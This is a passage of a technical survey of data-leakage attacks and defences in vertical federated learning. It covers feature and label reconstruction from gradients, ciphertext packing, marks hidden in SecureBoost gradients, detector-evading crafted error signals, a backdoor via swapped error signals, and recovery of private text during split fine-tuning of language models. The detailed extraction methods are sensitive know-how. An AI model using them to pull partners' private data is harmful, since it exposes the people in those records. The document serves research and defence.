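Hu and colleagues examined a bank that sees only its own gradient. The bank can work out the shop's partial scores when the batch is small enough, but it doesn't know the shop's weights or gradient. They proved that what the bank can learn depends on whether the shop has one feature or several.

If the shop has one feature, the bank can recover it up to the sign. In the example, the scores (−0.8, −0.4, −1.2) give the proportions 2 : 1 : 3, but purchase counts of 4, 2 and 6 with a weight of −0.2 would give the same scores. The bank can find the scale from the update rule. If the first count is x, the others are x/2 and 3x/2. With the residuals (0.5, −0.5, 0.5), the gradient is 0.5x − 0.25x + 0.75x = x. The weight then changes by −0.2x, and the first customer's score changes by −0.2x². The bank saw a change of −0.8, so x² = 4 and x is either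 2 or −2. The bank can rule out −2 because a purchase count can't be negative.

Scores from a single batch give proportions only among the customers in that batch. Reshuffling mixes customers from different batches, which lets the bank link the proportions. Hu and colleagues show that with m batches per pass, the bank very probably has the whole column after ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1 passes, with a minimum of two. For 1,000 batches, that is ten passes.

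The proof requires a batch no larger than the bank's number of columns, but a bank that departs from the protocol can handle larger batches. In the two-party version that Hu and colleagues study, the shop decrypts the masked gradient for the bank. Each value takes up about 64 bits, so a 2,048-bit Paillier key leaves room for up to 31 values in each ciphertext. The bank can use this room for extra equations computed with made-up columns, and its mask hides the packing from the shop. A bank with 13 columns could then handle batches of about 400 rows.

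If the shop has two or more features, the bank can't determine their values from the partial scores alone. For example, if a customer's record is (3, 4) and the weights are (1, 2), the score is 3 + 8 = 11. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives the record (−4, 3) and the weights (−2, 1), and the score is 8 + 3 = 11 again. If all the records and the weights rotate by the same angle, the gradient and the updated weights do too, and the scores match in every later round. Any angle works, so infinitely many tables fit everything the bank has seen. Knowing that training started with all weights at zero doesn't help the bank, because zero weights stay zero under any rotation.

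This theorem also implies that the unencrypted partial scores in Baidu's protocol do not reveal the features on their own. The unknown weights and unknown features multiply each other, so the rotations remain however many rounds the bank observes. Yang and colleagues had concluded, by counting equations and unknowns, that the scores alone would reveal the features after enough rounds. Their formula gives 11 rounds for 256 rows and ten features.

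The decrypted gradient can remove the ambiguity because it is computed from the shop's actual columns. If the customer with the record (3, 4) has a residual of 0.5 and is alone in the batch, the gradient is (1.5, 2). The rotated record would give (−2, 1.5), so a bank that sees the true gradient can reject it. One gradient isn't always enough when the shop has many features, since some rotations leave that gradient unchanged. Once the bank has as many independent gradients as the shop has features, only the trivial rotation fits, and the equations of the reverse multiplication attack have a single solution.

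Even without the gradient, the shop has less privacy than "infinitely many tables" suggests, because a rotation keeps all lengths and angles, so the bank can still learn exactly how far apart any two customers' records are. The bank could also undo the rotation if it already had as many full, independent customer records as the shop has features. Li and colleagues studied the closely related question of how much of the victim's data an attacker must already have to reconstruct the rest. Hu and colleagues proved their results on features but tested only label recovery in their experiments.

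The protocols above therefore expose different things:

| Protocol | Shop's partial scores | Shop's gradient | What a semi-honest bank can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues | encrypted, but computable for small batches | known from the weights | all features, for small batches |
| FATE with a coordinator | encrypted | known to the shop and the coordinator | all features, if the coordinator colludes |
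| Baidu (Yang and colleagues) | unencrypted | masked | one feature up to its sign, or several up to a rotation |

### Neural networks with frozen weights

A neural network's layers have many outputs and usually biases, so each gradient contains more equations than in logistic regression. *CAFE* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses these extra equations in an attack. The attacker is a server that chooses the batches, knows the model's weights and reads the gradient for each batch. It has no labels or features, so it initially knows neither X nor D in G = XᵀD. A label party that picks the batches and decrypts the gradients would be in at least as good a position to carry out the attack.

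The attack has three steps.

1. **Recover the error signals.** The bias gradient of a batch is the sum of its customers' error signals. Suppose that three customers have errors r₁, r₂ and r₃ for one output, and that the server sees the sums for three batches of two: r₁ + r₂ = −0.2, r₁ + r₃ = 0.7 and r₂ + r₃ = −0.3. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third gives 2r₁ = 0.8, so r₁ = 0.4, and then r₂ = −0.6 and r₃ = 0.3. The server does this for all customers and outputs at once by gradually adjusting a guess until it matches every sum.
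2. **Recover the inputs to the first fully connected layer.** The server now knows D, so it solves the weight gradients for X as a label party would.
3. **Recover the original images.** If convolutional layers come before that layer, X is a processed version of the image. The server adjusts random images until they produce the right X and the right gradients, with a penalty for noisy pixels.

For a network with only fully connected layers, the attack ends after the second step.

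Jin and colleagues prove that the first step works whenever the batch is smaller than the dataset, and the second when the layer also has more outputs than the dataset has examples. Their experiments with 1,024 outputs and 800 images meet this condition. The condition on the second step is stricter than necessary, because the server can also apply the first step's method to the weight gradients. This separates out each customer's matrix of features times errors, which the server can divide by that customer's errors, since it already knows them. A narrow layer therefore does not protect the features if the errors are nonzero and the server sees enough different batches.

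Both proofs assume that the weights stay fixed, because otherwise a customer's error signal would change between batches. A server that keeps sending out the same weights is no longer training a model, and the other parties could notice.

With fixed weights and four simulated parties, the attack recovered all 800 images for batch sizes from 10 to 100. Image quality was measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where higher is a closer match. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the attack scored between about 31 and 39, and larger batches didn't lower the score. Five earlier attacks scored between 4 and 19 on the same three image sets with a batch of 40. Most of the improvement over them comes from the second step. When the third step ignored the recovered X, the score on CIFAR-10 fell from 32 to 13.

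The attack was weaker while the model was learning. On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction score fell from 31 to 25 as the learning rate rose from 0.0001 to 0.001. In a run on handwritten digits, it reached about 21 by the time the model had 68% accuracy, a poor result for that task. Fast-changing weights offer some protection, though large batches offer none. The researchers also tried a defence in which each party replaces its gradient with random numbers arranged in the same size order. This cut the score from about 29 to 8, while the training loss followed a similar course to the loss without the defence.

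### Crafted error signals

Even when the label party doesn't see the feature party's weight gradient, it can influence what the feature party's model learns. In a split network, the feature party updates its bottom model with whatever error signals the label party sends, then sends back activations. *URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024; presented at NDSS 2025) uses this to train the bottom model to leak the feature party's features.

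The bank first needs labeled example records with all the features, both its own and the shop's. These records come from people outside the training set, and the main experiments use one for every ten training records. For the credit data, that is about 2,000 people whose shop records the bank already has. The bank uses the example records to train an encoder that imitates the shop's bottom model and a decoder that reconstructs the shop's features from the encoder's activations and the bank's own.

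Once joint training starts, the bank replaces its top model with a classifier that predicts both the customer's label and whether the activations came from the bank's encoder or from the shop. The bank then sends the shop error signals that push the shop's activations towards the encoder's activations for customers with the same label. After enough rounds, the shop's model produces activations that the bank's decoder can decode.

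Using the labels helps to hide the attack. Earlier attacks of this kind, such as FSHA, ignored the labels, so their error signals looked unlike those of honest training. The detector SplitGuard occasionally swaps in random labels and checks whether the error signals change as they should. Gradient Scrutinizer checks whether customers with the same label get more similar error signals than customers with different labels. Yao and colleagues' attack passed both tests on average, while both detectors caught FSHA on the image data. A feature party normally has no labels, so it would struggle to run either test without help from the party it suspects.

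The attack works well on images. For handwritten digits with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, its mean squared error was 0.013, or about 6% of the pixel range for a typical pixel. FSHA's error was 0.054, or 0.52 when SplitGuard stopped it early. The results are weaker for tables, which vertical federated learning mostly uses. Yao and colleagues rescaled each column to a variance of 1, so an attacker who always guessed the average would have an error of about 1. The attack's error was 0.42 on the credit data. On a table of network traffic from connected devices, it was 1.38, or 1.33 for a variant that trains all the models together. Both of these errors were lower than those of the rival attacks, but probably higher than the error from guessing the average.

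The attack also depends on what the bank knows about the shop's model. When the bank built its encoder from plain fully connected layers and the shop used a convolutional network, the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.03 to 0.25. When the bank used clothing images instead of digits as its example records, the error on digits was between 0.11 and 0.23. The error also rose when several victims each held part of the features.

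*LightSplit* (2026) argues that victims can detect manipulated gradients, and treats passive reconstruction as the main practical threat. The claim about detection fits FSHA better than Yao and colleagues' attack, which passed the same kind of detection test. Passive attacks are also a real threat. In *HFIA* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the party that runs the top model inferred sensitive client features with up to 99% accuracy before training had finished, using example records for less than 1% of the data.

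Both these attacks use the shop's unencrypted activations, so a protocol that encrypts activations throughout would block them in their present form. But a bank that holds the key and decrypts the shop's weight gradient can still solve for the shop's features.

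## How can the feature party recover the error signals and the labels?

The shop has an easier task than the bank because it must see its own gradient to update its weights, even if a mask hides that gradient from the bank. With enough independent features, the shop can use the gradient to solve for every residual in the batch, as Yang and colleagues noted.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) infer the labels from these residuals in *Residue-based Label Protection Mechanisms in Vertical Logistic Regression*. Their attack needs only one gradient per batch, and the shop sends no false messages.

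### What a residual reveals

In exact logistic regression, a negative residual always means a default, however good or bad the model is, because the predicted probability is strictly between 0 and 1. (Tan and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their signs are reversed.)

The shop can also use the size of the residual to recover the model's prediction. In the loan example, residuals of 0.731 and −0.622 mean that the model gave the two customers default probabilities of 0.731 and 0.378. Inverting the logistic curve gives full scores of 1.0 and −0.5. If the shop's own partial scores were 0.3 and −0.1, the bank's must have been 0.7 and −0.4, which are weighted sums of each customer's values in the bank's private columns. By tracking how these sums change from pass to pass, the shop can work out how similar any two customers are in the bank's table. A bank that sees the shop's partial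 scores can do the same for the shop's table.

### The straight-line approximation

When a protocol replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, the sign of the residual does not always reveal the label. The residual is z/4 − y/2, where z is the score and y is +1 for a default and −1 for a repaid loan, and it has no fixed range. A defaulter with a score of 3 has a residual of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, which is positive, like that of a customer who repaid. According to Hu and colleagues, the sign is reliable while the score stays below 2 in absolute value. Beyond that, the sign is wrong only for customers whom the model classifies correctly. A customer with a score of 3 who repaid would have a residual of 1.25, which has the right sign.

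Scores start at zero if the weights do, and there is a limit to how fast they can grow. Suppose that every customer's record, across both tables, has length at most 1, and that the gradient is an average over the batch. Let ‖w‖ be the length of the weight vector. No score can exceed ‖w‖, so no residual can exceed ‖w‖/4 + 1/2, and one step lengthens the weight vector by at most η times that amount:

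‖w_new‖ ≤ (1 + η/4)‖w‖ + η/2.

Adding 2 to both sides turns this into

‖w_new‖ + 2 ≤ (1 + η/4)(‖w‖ + 2).

Starting from zero, the length after t steps is therefore at most 2(1 + η/4)^t − 2. This stays below 2 as long as

t < log 2 / log(1 + η/4).

For a learning rate of 0.01, the sign is certain to be right for 277 steps, and for 0.1, for 28 steps.

The guarantee covers only 2,770 customers for a shop with ten columns, because the shop can solve batches of ten for 277 steps. It also depends on how the firms scale their data. If 23 columns each have a variance of 1, a typical record has a squared length of 23, which multiplies the effective learning rate by 23 and cuts the 277 steps to about 12.

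In practice the sign should remain useful for much longer, because the bound assumes that every step pushes the weights in the same direction at full strength. The approximate loss, log 2 − yz/2 + z²/8, equals (z − 2y)²/8 plus a constant, so training fits the scores to targets of +2 and −2 by least squares. Few scores should overshoot these targets when the features predict the label only roughly, as with loan defaults. If the classes are easy to separate, many scores end up close to the targets and some overshoot. The shop can avoid this by using the gradients from the first pass, since the labels don't change afterwards.

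Hu and colleagues tested whether the sign criterion identifies the labels, using credit data and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their experiments did not include solving the equations for the residuals. The evidence for that step comes from Li and colleagues, who carried it out in FATE.

### Do large batches prevent the attack?

Tan and colleagues expect the feature party to have enough equations because many companies have thousands of features and prefer small batches. But many tables have far fewer columns. With 11 columns and a batch of 256, the shop has 245 more unknowns than equations, so a firm might reasonably conclude that its labels are safe.

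The first training step is an exception if all the weights start at zero, because every score is then zero and every residual is exactly 0.5 or −0.5, in both the exact and the approximate version. Suppose the shop has one column, with 2 purchases for one customer and 3 for another. The gradient can only be 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 or −2.5, and each value corresponds to a different pair of labels. With 11 columns and 30 customers, the shop can try all the label combinations for 19 customers, about 524,000, and solve the equations for the other 11. The search becomes infeasible well before 256 customers, and random starting weights prevent it in this exact form. Even then, counting equations overstates the protection, because it treats each unknown as if it could be any number.

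In a defence designed by Tan and colleagues, the bank sends the shop a list of rows that mixes the real batch with decoys. The list always has more rows than the shop has columns, and the shop can't tell which rows are real. The bank sets the decoys' residuals to zero before encrypting all the residuals, so the decoys don't change the gradient and the model loses no accuracy. According to Tan and colleagues, the shop would have to try every possible size and composition of the real batch.

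The solution the shop wants is mostly zeros, so the shop can search faster with standard signal-processing methods for finding such solutions. If the shop has 100 columns and only 20 of 300 listed rows are real, the true residuals are almost certainly the only solution with so few nonzero entries, and these methods would usually find it. The decoys therefore help only if the real batch is also large compared with the number of columns.

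### Packing extra equations into one ciphertext

In Hu and colleagues' attack, a malicious shop can get more equations than it has columns the same way a malicious bank does, by packing up to 31 values into each Paillier ciphertext.

To place two encrypted numbers u and v side by side, the shop multiplies one of them by a large known number and adds the other:

Enc(u) + 2⁶⁴ · Enc(v) = Enc(u + 2⁶⁴v).

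The same trick works in decimal. Suppose the bank has encoded the residuals 0.731 and −0.622 as the whole numbers 731 and −622. The shop adds 1,000 to each to make both positive, which gives encryptions of 1,731 and 378. It multiplies the second by 10,000 and adds the first. The decrypted result is 3,781,731, which the shop splits into 378 and 1,731. Subtracting 1,000 from each gives back −622 and 731.

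In an honest round, a shop with 11 features computes 11 encrypted gradient entries, adds a mask to each, and asks the bank to decrypt them. A malicious shop can instead pack 31 values into each of the 11 ciphertexts, for a total of 341, which is enough for a batch of 256 customers. It calculates these values from columns that it makes up. The most convenient column contains a 1 for one customer and a 0 for everyone else, because its gradient is that customer's residual. With one such column per customer, the 256 residuals fit into nine ciphertexts, and the shop has no equations to solve. It then computes its real gradient from the residuals and its own table, so the model trains normally.

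The shop's mask hides the packing, but the bank can limit the mask's size. For instance, an honest 64-bit value with a mask 40 bits longer would be about 104 bits long, so the bank could refuse to return anything much longer. This removes most of the space for packing, but a malicious shop can still replace each gradient entry with one customer's residual and learn the labels of 11 customers of its choice per batch.

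Larger batches also help prevent recovery, up to a point. A shop with 11 features has only 341 values, so it can't recover a batch of 1,000 this way. With 100 features it would have 3,100 values, and a batch of 1,000 might no longer be large enough to prevent recovery.

### Columns that add no equations

A semi-honest shop can have fewer independent equations than columns. Tables often use one-hot encoding, which stores a category as a group of yes/no columns, one per possible value, with a single 1 in each row. Suppose a shop has two columns for sex, four for education and three for marital status. Each group adds up to 1 for every customer, so all three groups have the same total, and the nine columns give at most seven independent equations. If nobody in the batch is divorced, that column contains only zeros, and the shop loses another equation. A constant column also adds no equation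 if the table already has a one-hot group.

When two customers have identical records, the shop learns only the sum of their residuals, but this sometimes reveals both labels. Each residual in exact logistic regression is between −1 and 1, so a sum below −1 means both customers defaulted, and a sum above 1 means both repaid. In a first step from zero weights, the sum is −1 if both defaulted, 0 if one did and 1 if neither did, although a sum of 0 doesn't show which customer defaulted.

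Redundant columns are thus a weak defence. The shop can make up for them by adding random columns, and it can keep the weights of those columns at zero so that they don't affect the model. The bank sees only that the shop has more columns than expected, if it knows how many to expect.

### Neural networks and large batches

In a neural network, the relevant number of columns is the width of a layer. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Zou et al., 2021) studies a design in which each party's network produces one score per class. The label party adds the scores and applies a softmax. The error signals stay encrypted, and each feature party receives only the decrypted gradient for its own weights.

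Each customer's row of error signals contains a probability for each class, with 1 subtracted for the true class, so the only negative entry marks the label. Liu, Zou and colleagues prove that the feature party can recover every label if the batch is no larger than the rank of the inputs to its last layer.

For larger batches, the feature party can use an attack called gradient inversion. It starts from random guesses for each customer's label and for the other party's scores, and calculates the gradient those guesses would produce. It then adjusts the guesses until this gradient matches the real one. It doesn't need any labels in advance. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the attack recovered 97.7% of the labels in batches of 128, 93.4% in batches of 512 and 89.3% in batches of 2,048. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it recovered between 99.9% and 92.2% for the same batch sizes.

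The parties used a ResNet-20 network in this comparison, which normally produces 64 numbers per image before its last layer. If it did here, the largest batch was 32 times larger than the proof allows. The attack can still work because it has to find only which entry in each row of the error signals is negative. A rough count of information also suggests that this is possible. The gradient for ten classes and 64 inputs contains 640 numbers, or about 20,000 bits at 32 bits each, whereas 2,048 labels with ten possible values take up only about 6,800 bits.

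As a defence, Liu, Zou and colleagues propose a "confusional autoencoder", a pair of small networks that the label party trains on random labels before the joint training begins. The encoder turns each true label into a list of class probabilities that favours the wrong classes, and the decoder turns the list back into the true label. The parties train the joint model on these fake labels, and the label party decodes the model's predictions. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with batches of 2,048, where random guessing would recover 10% of the labels.

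| Defence | Labels recovered | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 81.5% |
| Laplace noise on the gradients | 14.4% | 46.9% |
| Sending only part of the gradient | 87.4% | 18.2% |
| Rounding gradients to 12 levels | 89.0% | 71.1% |
| Confusional autoencoder | 24.7–29.7% | 80.3–80.6% |
| Autoencoder and rounding | 6.0–6.1% | 72.5–79.1% |

The autoencoder lowers accuracy by about one point, much less than the other defences do. However, the test measures only how often the attacker names the correct class. The encoder gives every customer in a class the same fake label, and at the start of training the predictions are nearly the same for everyone, so customers in the same class have nearly the same error signals. If the batch is small enough to solve exactly, an attacker could group the customers by comparing their whole rows of error signals instead of looking for the negative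 entry. It wouldn't know which class each group was, but in a loan dataset the small group is obviously the defaulters.

Liu, Zou and colleagues also show that a malicious feature party can misuse error signals without reading them. Suppose it wants the model to approve any application containing a certain pattern. It needs to know only one customer in the approved class. For customers with the pattern, it replaces the encrypted error signals it received with those of the known customer. The model then learns to associate the pattern with approval, while its accuracy on other customers remains high. In some of their tests on images and text, this kind of attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

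### Label enumeration

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LEA*, a label enumeration attack, take almost nothing from the gradient. They assume that the feature party's own data fall into natural groups that correspond to the labels. The attack has four steps:

1. The shop divides its customers into as many clusters as there are labels, using only its own features.
2. It lists every way of assigning the labels to the clusters. For loans there are two, since either cluster could be the defaulters.
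3. For each assignment, it trains a copy of its model for one round as if the labels were true.
4. It compares the resulting gradients with the one it receives in the first round of joint training. The assignment with the closest match wins, and the shop finishes training that copy to predict labels.

With two classes, the feature party only has to use the gradient to decide which of two label assignments is correct, so batch size offers no protection. In logistic regression on a breast-cancer dataset, the gradient for the correct assignment had a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the real gradient, compared with −0.438 for the wrong assignment. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones.) Adding noise to the gradients did little against the attack, even when there was enough noise to damage the model considerably, because the correct assignment still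 matched best.

With ten classes, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign labels to the clusters, too many to test. A faster version handles two clusters at a time and needs only 190 models, which took Jiang and colleagues 82 minutes on a desktop computer. It predicted the labels of handwritten digits with 94% accuracy when the label party added up the parties' outputs, and with 83% accuracy when the label party trained its own top model.

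On the breast-cancer data, the attack predicted between 91.5% and 96.5% of the labels correctly without any labelled examples. On Give Me Some Credit, a loan dataset, accuracy was between 81% and 94%, but Jiang and colleagues note that one label is ten times as common as the other, so always guessing the common label would be right about 91% of the time. The shop's clusters matched the labels with 93.5% accuracy, only slightly better than always guessing the common label.

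The clustering attack also can't reveal anything that the shop's features don't predict. If a customer defaulted but everything the shop knows suggests otherwise, clustering would put that customer with the people who repaid, whereas solving for the residuals would reveal the default. When the label party has its own top model, the attack further assumes that the model's initial weights are all positive, but common ways of choosing them produce about as many negative weights as positive ones.

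Jiang and colleagues propose that the label party secretly rename the labels before training. This works for digits, where every class has about the same number of examples. It fails on the loan data because the attacker can identify the labels from the sizes of the clusters, and it fails on other data if the attacker knows a few true labels.

### Error signals sent unencrypted

Many systems that split neural networks send the error signals unencrypted because encryption is slow, so the feature party doesn't have to solve for them. If the label party only adds up class scores and applies a softmax, the negative entry in each error signal identifies the label. In Liu, Zou and colleagues' comparison, this direct method recovered every label.

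A top model makes this harder, because the feature party receives derivatives with respect to its activations, which are no longer tied to particular classes. For two classes, Oscar Li and colleagues proposed two methods in 2021 that still work. If the top model is a single linear layer, each customer's error signal is the residual multiplied by the same list of weights. The shop can then compare the following:

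- **Length.** Suppose that 5% of customers default and that the model, early in training, gives everyone a probability of 0.05. The residual is 0.05 for a customer who repaid and −0.95 for one who defaulted, so the defaulters' error signals are 19 times as long. Tan and colleagues point out that this method depends on one label being much rarer than the other.
- **Direction.** Residuals with opposite signs make the error signals point in opposite directions, so the customers split into two groups even if the labels are balanced.

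*HASSLE* (2025) extends the direction method to more than two classes. With one linear layer and a softmax on top, a customer's error signal is a sum of weight vectors, one per class. Each vector is multiplied by that class's predicted probability, or by that probability minus 1 for the true class. With ten classes at the start of training, the multiplier is about −0.9 for the true class and 0.1 for the others, so the true class dominates the direction. The attacker can compare a customer's error signal with that of someone whose label it knows. The method is weaker if the top model has several layers with ReLU functions between them, because each customer's error signal then passes through a different set of active connections.

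A feature party can still infer labels when the error signals are hidden. In a "model completion" attack, a feature party with a few labelled examples adds a small classifier to its own trained network and uses it to predict the labels of the other examples. On CIFAR-10 with 40 labelled examples, Liu, Zou and colleagues' autoencoder reduced the attack's accuracy only from 69.8% to about 65%. *LADSG* (2025) treats the parties' outputs and the returned gradients as separate sources of leakage, and combines defences for both.

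Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, argue that label inference attacks succeed mainly because the features in the usual test datasets match the labels closely. When they reassigned the labels to break this match, the attacks became much less accurate or failed entirely. They also found that moving one of the network's layers to the label party weakened the attacks substantially, and moving three made them no better than guessing.

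Their theoretical explanation is less convincing. They claim to prove that deeper layers contain more information about the labels, and conclude that the feature party's layers mostly just process features. But a layer calculated from the features can't contain more information about the true labels than the features do. They get around this in the proof by treating the labels as if the network produced them. Their measurements probably show that the information becomes easier to extract in deeper layers, which would still explain why model completion gets harder when the feature party has fewer of them. The defence doesn't stop a feature party that decrypts the gradient for a wide layer from recovering that layer's error signals, although a deeper top model makes them harder to translate into labels.

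### Fine-tuning language models

Firms also split language models to fine-tune them on private text using someone else's computers. The client keeps the first and last layers, and the server runs the large middle part. Like a feature party, the server has no labels and receives error signals for its outputs. The labels are especially sensitive here. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so the labels are the private text itself, shifted by one position.

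*Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao et al., 2026) explains why this arrangement leaks more than the decrypted weight gradients do. The server receives a separate error signal for every token of every example, so large batches don't mix the examples together. The examples are connected only because the loss is averaged over all the tokens. The server knows the number of tokens because it needs the list of valid positions to run its own layers.

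The attack is simplest if the client's last part is only the output layer, which has a weight vector for each possible token. As in the multi-class attack above, the error signal for a position is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its token's predicted probability, minus the vector of the true next token. The server knows its own output at that position, so it can calculate the probabilities and the sum. Subtracting the error signal from the sum leaves the vector of the true token, which the server looks up in the output layer.

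The server doesn't have the client's current output layers, but it can approximate them with the public version, because fine-tuning usually starts from a public model. If the client keeps several layers, the server guesses the tokens, computes the error signals they would cause in the public version, and adjusts the guesses until these match the actual error signals.

In Miao and colleagues' defence, the client trains its last layers on every token but sends the server error signals from a loss that covers only some of them. The client also multiplies these signals by a random factor and randomly changes their direction. Miao and colleagues report much better protection than earlier defences at similar fine-tuning quality.

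Leaving a token out of the loss removes its direct contribution to the signal. For the remaining tokens, scaling the signal by a random factor gives little protection by itself, because the server can ignore the length and look for the token whose predicted signal points in the same direction. The random change of direction therefore provides most of their protection, but a larger change also gives the server a less accurate signal for training its own layers.

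## Why are binary features and decision-tree bins easier to recover?

If the bank knows which values a feature can take, it may need far fewer equations. Suppose that one of the shop's columns records whether a customer has a store card, and that the three customers in a batch have residuals of 0.731, −0.622 and 0.269. The gradient for this column is the sum of the cardholders' residuals. There are eight possible groups of cardholders, and each gives a different sum:

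| Cardholders | Gradient |
|---|---|
| nobody | 0 |
| first | 0.731 |
| second | −0.622 |
| third | 0.269 |
| first and second | 0.109 |
| first and third | 1.000 |
| second and third | −0.353 |
| all three | 0.378 |

Because the card column contains only 0s and 1s, a bank that decrypts a gradient of 1.000 knows that the first and third customers have cards. If the column could contain any number, the bank would need three gradients to recover it.

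Finding the numbers in a list that add up to a given total is called the subset-sum problem. A batch of b customers has 2^b possible groups, and a 64-bit gradient can distinguish at most 2^64 of them. For a batch of 256, the bank therefore needs at least four gradients, compared with 256 for an arbitrary column. Four may be enough in principle, but the bank still has to find the right group. It can check all of the billion or so possible groups in a batch of 30, but not all of those in a batch of 256.

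Recovery also requires different subsets of residuals to have different sums. In a first step from zero weights, every residual is 0.5 or −0.5, so the gradient reveals only how many more cardholders in the subset repaid than defaulted.

### Boosted trees add up gradients in bins

Gradient-boosted decision trees, such as those built by the popular XGBoost library, always produce sums of this kind. A decision tree sorts customers by a series of questions, such as whether they are 18 or younger, and boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. To choose a question, the algorithm needs two numbers per customer, the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the customer's score. For yes/no labels, these are the residual g = p − y and h = p(1 − p). Papers on trees call g the customer's gradient. A question that divides the customers into a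 left and a right group has the score

½ [ g_L²/(h_L + λ) + g_R²/(h_R + λ) − g²/(h + λ) ] − γ,

where g_L and h_L are sums over the left group, g_R and h_R are sums over the right group, g and h are the totals, and λ and γ are constants that discourage complicated trees.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *SecureBoost*, adapted this calculation to vertical federated learning, and FATE includes their protocol. It chooses each question as follows:

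1. The bank encrypts g and h for every customer and sends them to the shop.
2. The shop divides each of its features into bins, such as age ranges, and adds up the encrypted values in each bin.
3. The bank decrypts the sums, calculates the score of every possible question and tells the shop which one is best.
4. The shop records the threshold and tells the bank which customers go left.

The sums have the form XᵀD. D lists the customers' gradients, which the bank calculated itself. X has one row per customer and one column per bin, and contains a 1 wherever a customer belongs to a bin. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the calculation this way in *Bilateral Differentially Private Vertical Federated Boosted Decision Trees* and conclude that the encryption-based methods do not protect the feature party.

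Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that the bank sees the sums for every candidate question, although it needs only the best question. Current software works the same way. In the encrypted version of XGBoost that Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) built for NVIDIA's federated learning framework, the label party still decrypts the sums for every bin. Xu's team mainly wanted to hide the labels from the feature parties.

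### Working out the order of three people

Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos (2020), in *Mitigating Leakage in Federated Learning with Trusted Hardware*, give an example with three people. The shop's feature has the values 20, 30 and 15, and the bank's gradients for these people are −1, 0.6 and 0.2. The shop can divide them in two places:

- **Between 15 and 20.** The bank decrypts 0.2 for the lower side and −0.4 for the upper side. Only the third person's gradient gives 0.2, since no other group adds up to that number. The third person therefore has the lowest value.
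- **Between 20 and 30.** The sums are −0.8 and 0.6. Only the second person's gradient gives 0.6, so the second person has the highest value.

The bank now knows that the order is third, first, second, but it doesn't know the values 15, 20 and 30.

The order of people's feature values can reveal a lot to an attacker who knows roughly how the values are distributed, for example from a census. Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos tested this on a loan dataset with 150,000 people. An attacker who sorted people by the inferred order and then assigned values from an approximate distribution guessed 78% of ages within two years and 81% of salaries within $1,000. An attacker who knew only the minimum and maximum did much worse.

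They do not explain how the bank would find the right groups among 150,000 people, which is impossible by trial and error. The sums also do not show how people rank within a bin. A semi-honest bank can probably do best near the bottom of a tree, because it knows which customers reach each node. If only 20 do, it has about a million groups to check. It also does better with later trees, because if everyone starts with the same predicted probability, the first tree's gradients have only two values. The sums then reveal how many customers and defaulters are in each bin, but not who they are.

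### Marks in the unused digits

A bank can avoid the search if it is willing to alter the numbers it encrypts. Weng and colleagues designed an attack of this kind, called "reverse sum", on FATE's version of SecureBoost. The encryption works on 1,024-bit numbers, but a gradient takes up only 64 bits, and the software normally fills the other 960 with zeros. In the attack, the bank replaces those zeros with marks that identify the customers.

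In decimal, the marks for four customers could be 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000. The shop adds up the encrypted numbers in a bin as usual, and if the decrypted sum ends in 0101, the bin contains the first and third customers. The marks are in the least significant digits, so they barely affect the choice of questions.

If the bank marks each customer with one binary digit, the ciphertexts for g and h together have room for 1,860 customers per tree. To mark more, the bank can use a larger number base and let several customers share a digit. The digit then gives the number of those customers in the bin, and random numbers added to the marks help identify which ones they are. Identifying them is another subset-sum problem, which becomes ambiguous when many marked customers fall into the same bin. The table gives the results for two of the shop's features in the credit data.

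| Customers sharing a digit | Customers marked | Placed correctly, feature with 33 bins | Placed correctly, feature with 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,860 | 1,860 (100%) | 1,860 (100%) |
| 3 | 2,784 | 2,784 (100%) | 1,047 (38%) |
| 7 | about 4,340 | 2,138 (49%) | 876 (20%) |
| 15 | about 6,960 | 2,379 (34%) | 1,340 (19%) |
| 31 | about 11,530 | 2,028 (18%) | 821 (7%) |

Guessing between two bins would be right about half the time or more, so the percentages presumably count only the customers the search managed to place. On a small table of students' grades, the success rate also rose with the number of bins, to above 50% with about 30 bins.

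The 100% in the first row applies to 1,860 of the roughly 24,000 customers in the training data. But the bank encrypts new gradients for every tree, so it could mark different customers each time and cover them all in 13 trees.

Weng and colleagues describe the bank as semi-honest because training proceeds normally. Yu and colleagues classify the attack as active, which seems more accurate, since an honest bank would not put marks in its gradients. The shop again sees only ciphertexts, so it can't detect the marks.

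To turn bins into values, the bank needs some customers whose shop records it already has. With 320 such customers, it found the boundaries of every bin. With five, it found 11% of the boundaries for the feature with 33 bins.

Weng and colleagues then trained a model on the bank's own data and the stolen bins. Its accuracy was 81.23%, the same as that of a model trained on the real data, regardless of the number of known customers. This is expected, because a decision tree uses only the order of the values. However, the result is weak evidence that the stolen data is commercially valuable, because the first tree that Cheng and colleagues trained on the same dataset was right 78% of the time without identifying any defaulters. Weng and colleagues do not report how accurate a model would be with the bank's features alone.

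### What would stop the bank from reading the sums?

The shop could use fewer, larger bins, but this would make the model less precise and wouldn't affect marks that use one digit per customer. It could also add a random number to the unused digits of each encrypted sum before returning it. This would scramble the marks with little extra computation, but the bank would still see the ordinary sums.

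Cheng and colleagues suggest comparing the scores under encryption, so that the bank learns only the best sums from each party. They expected this to slow training considerably and did not include it.

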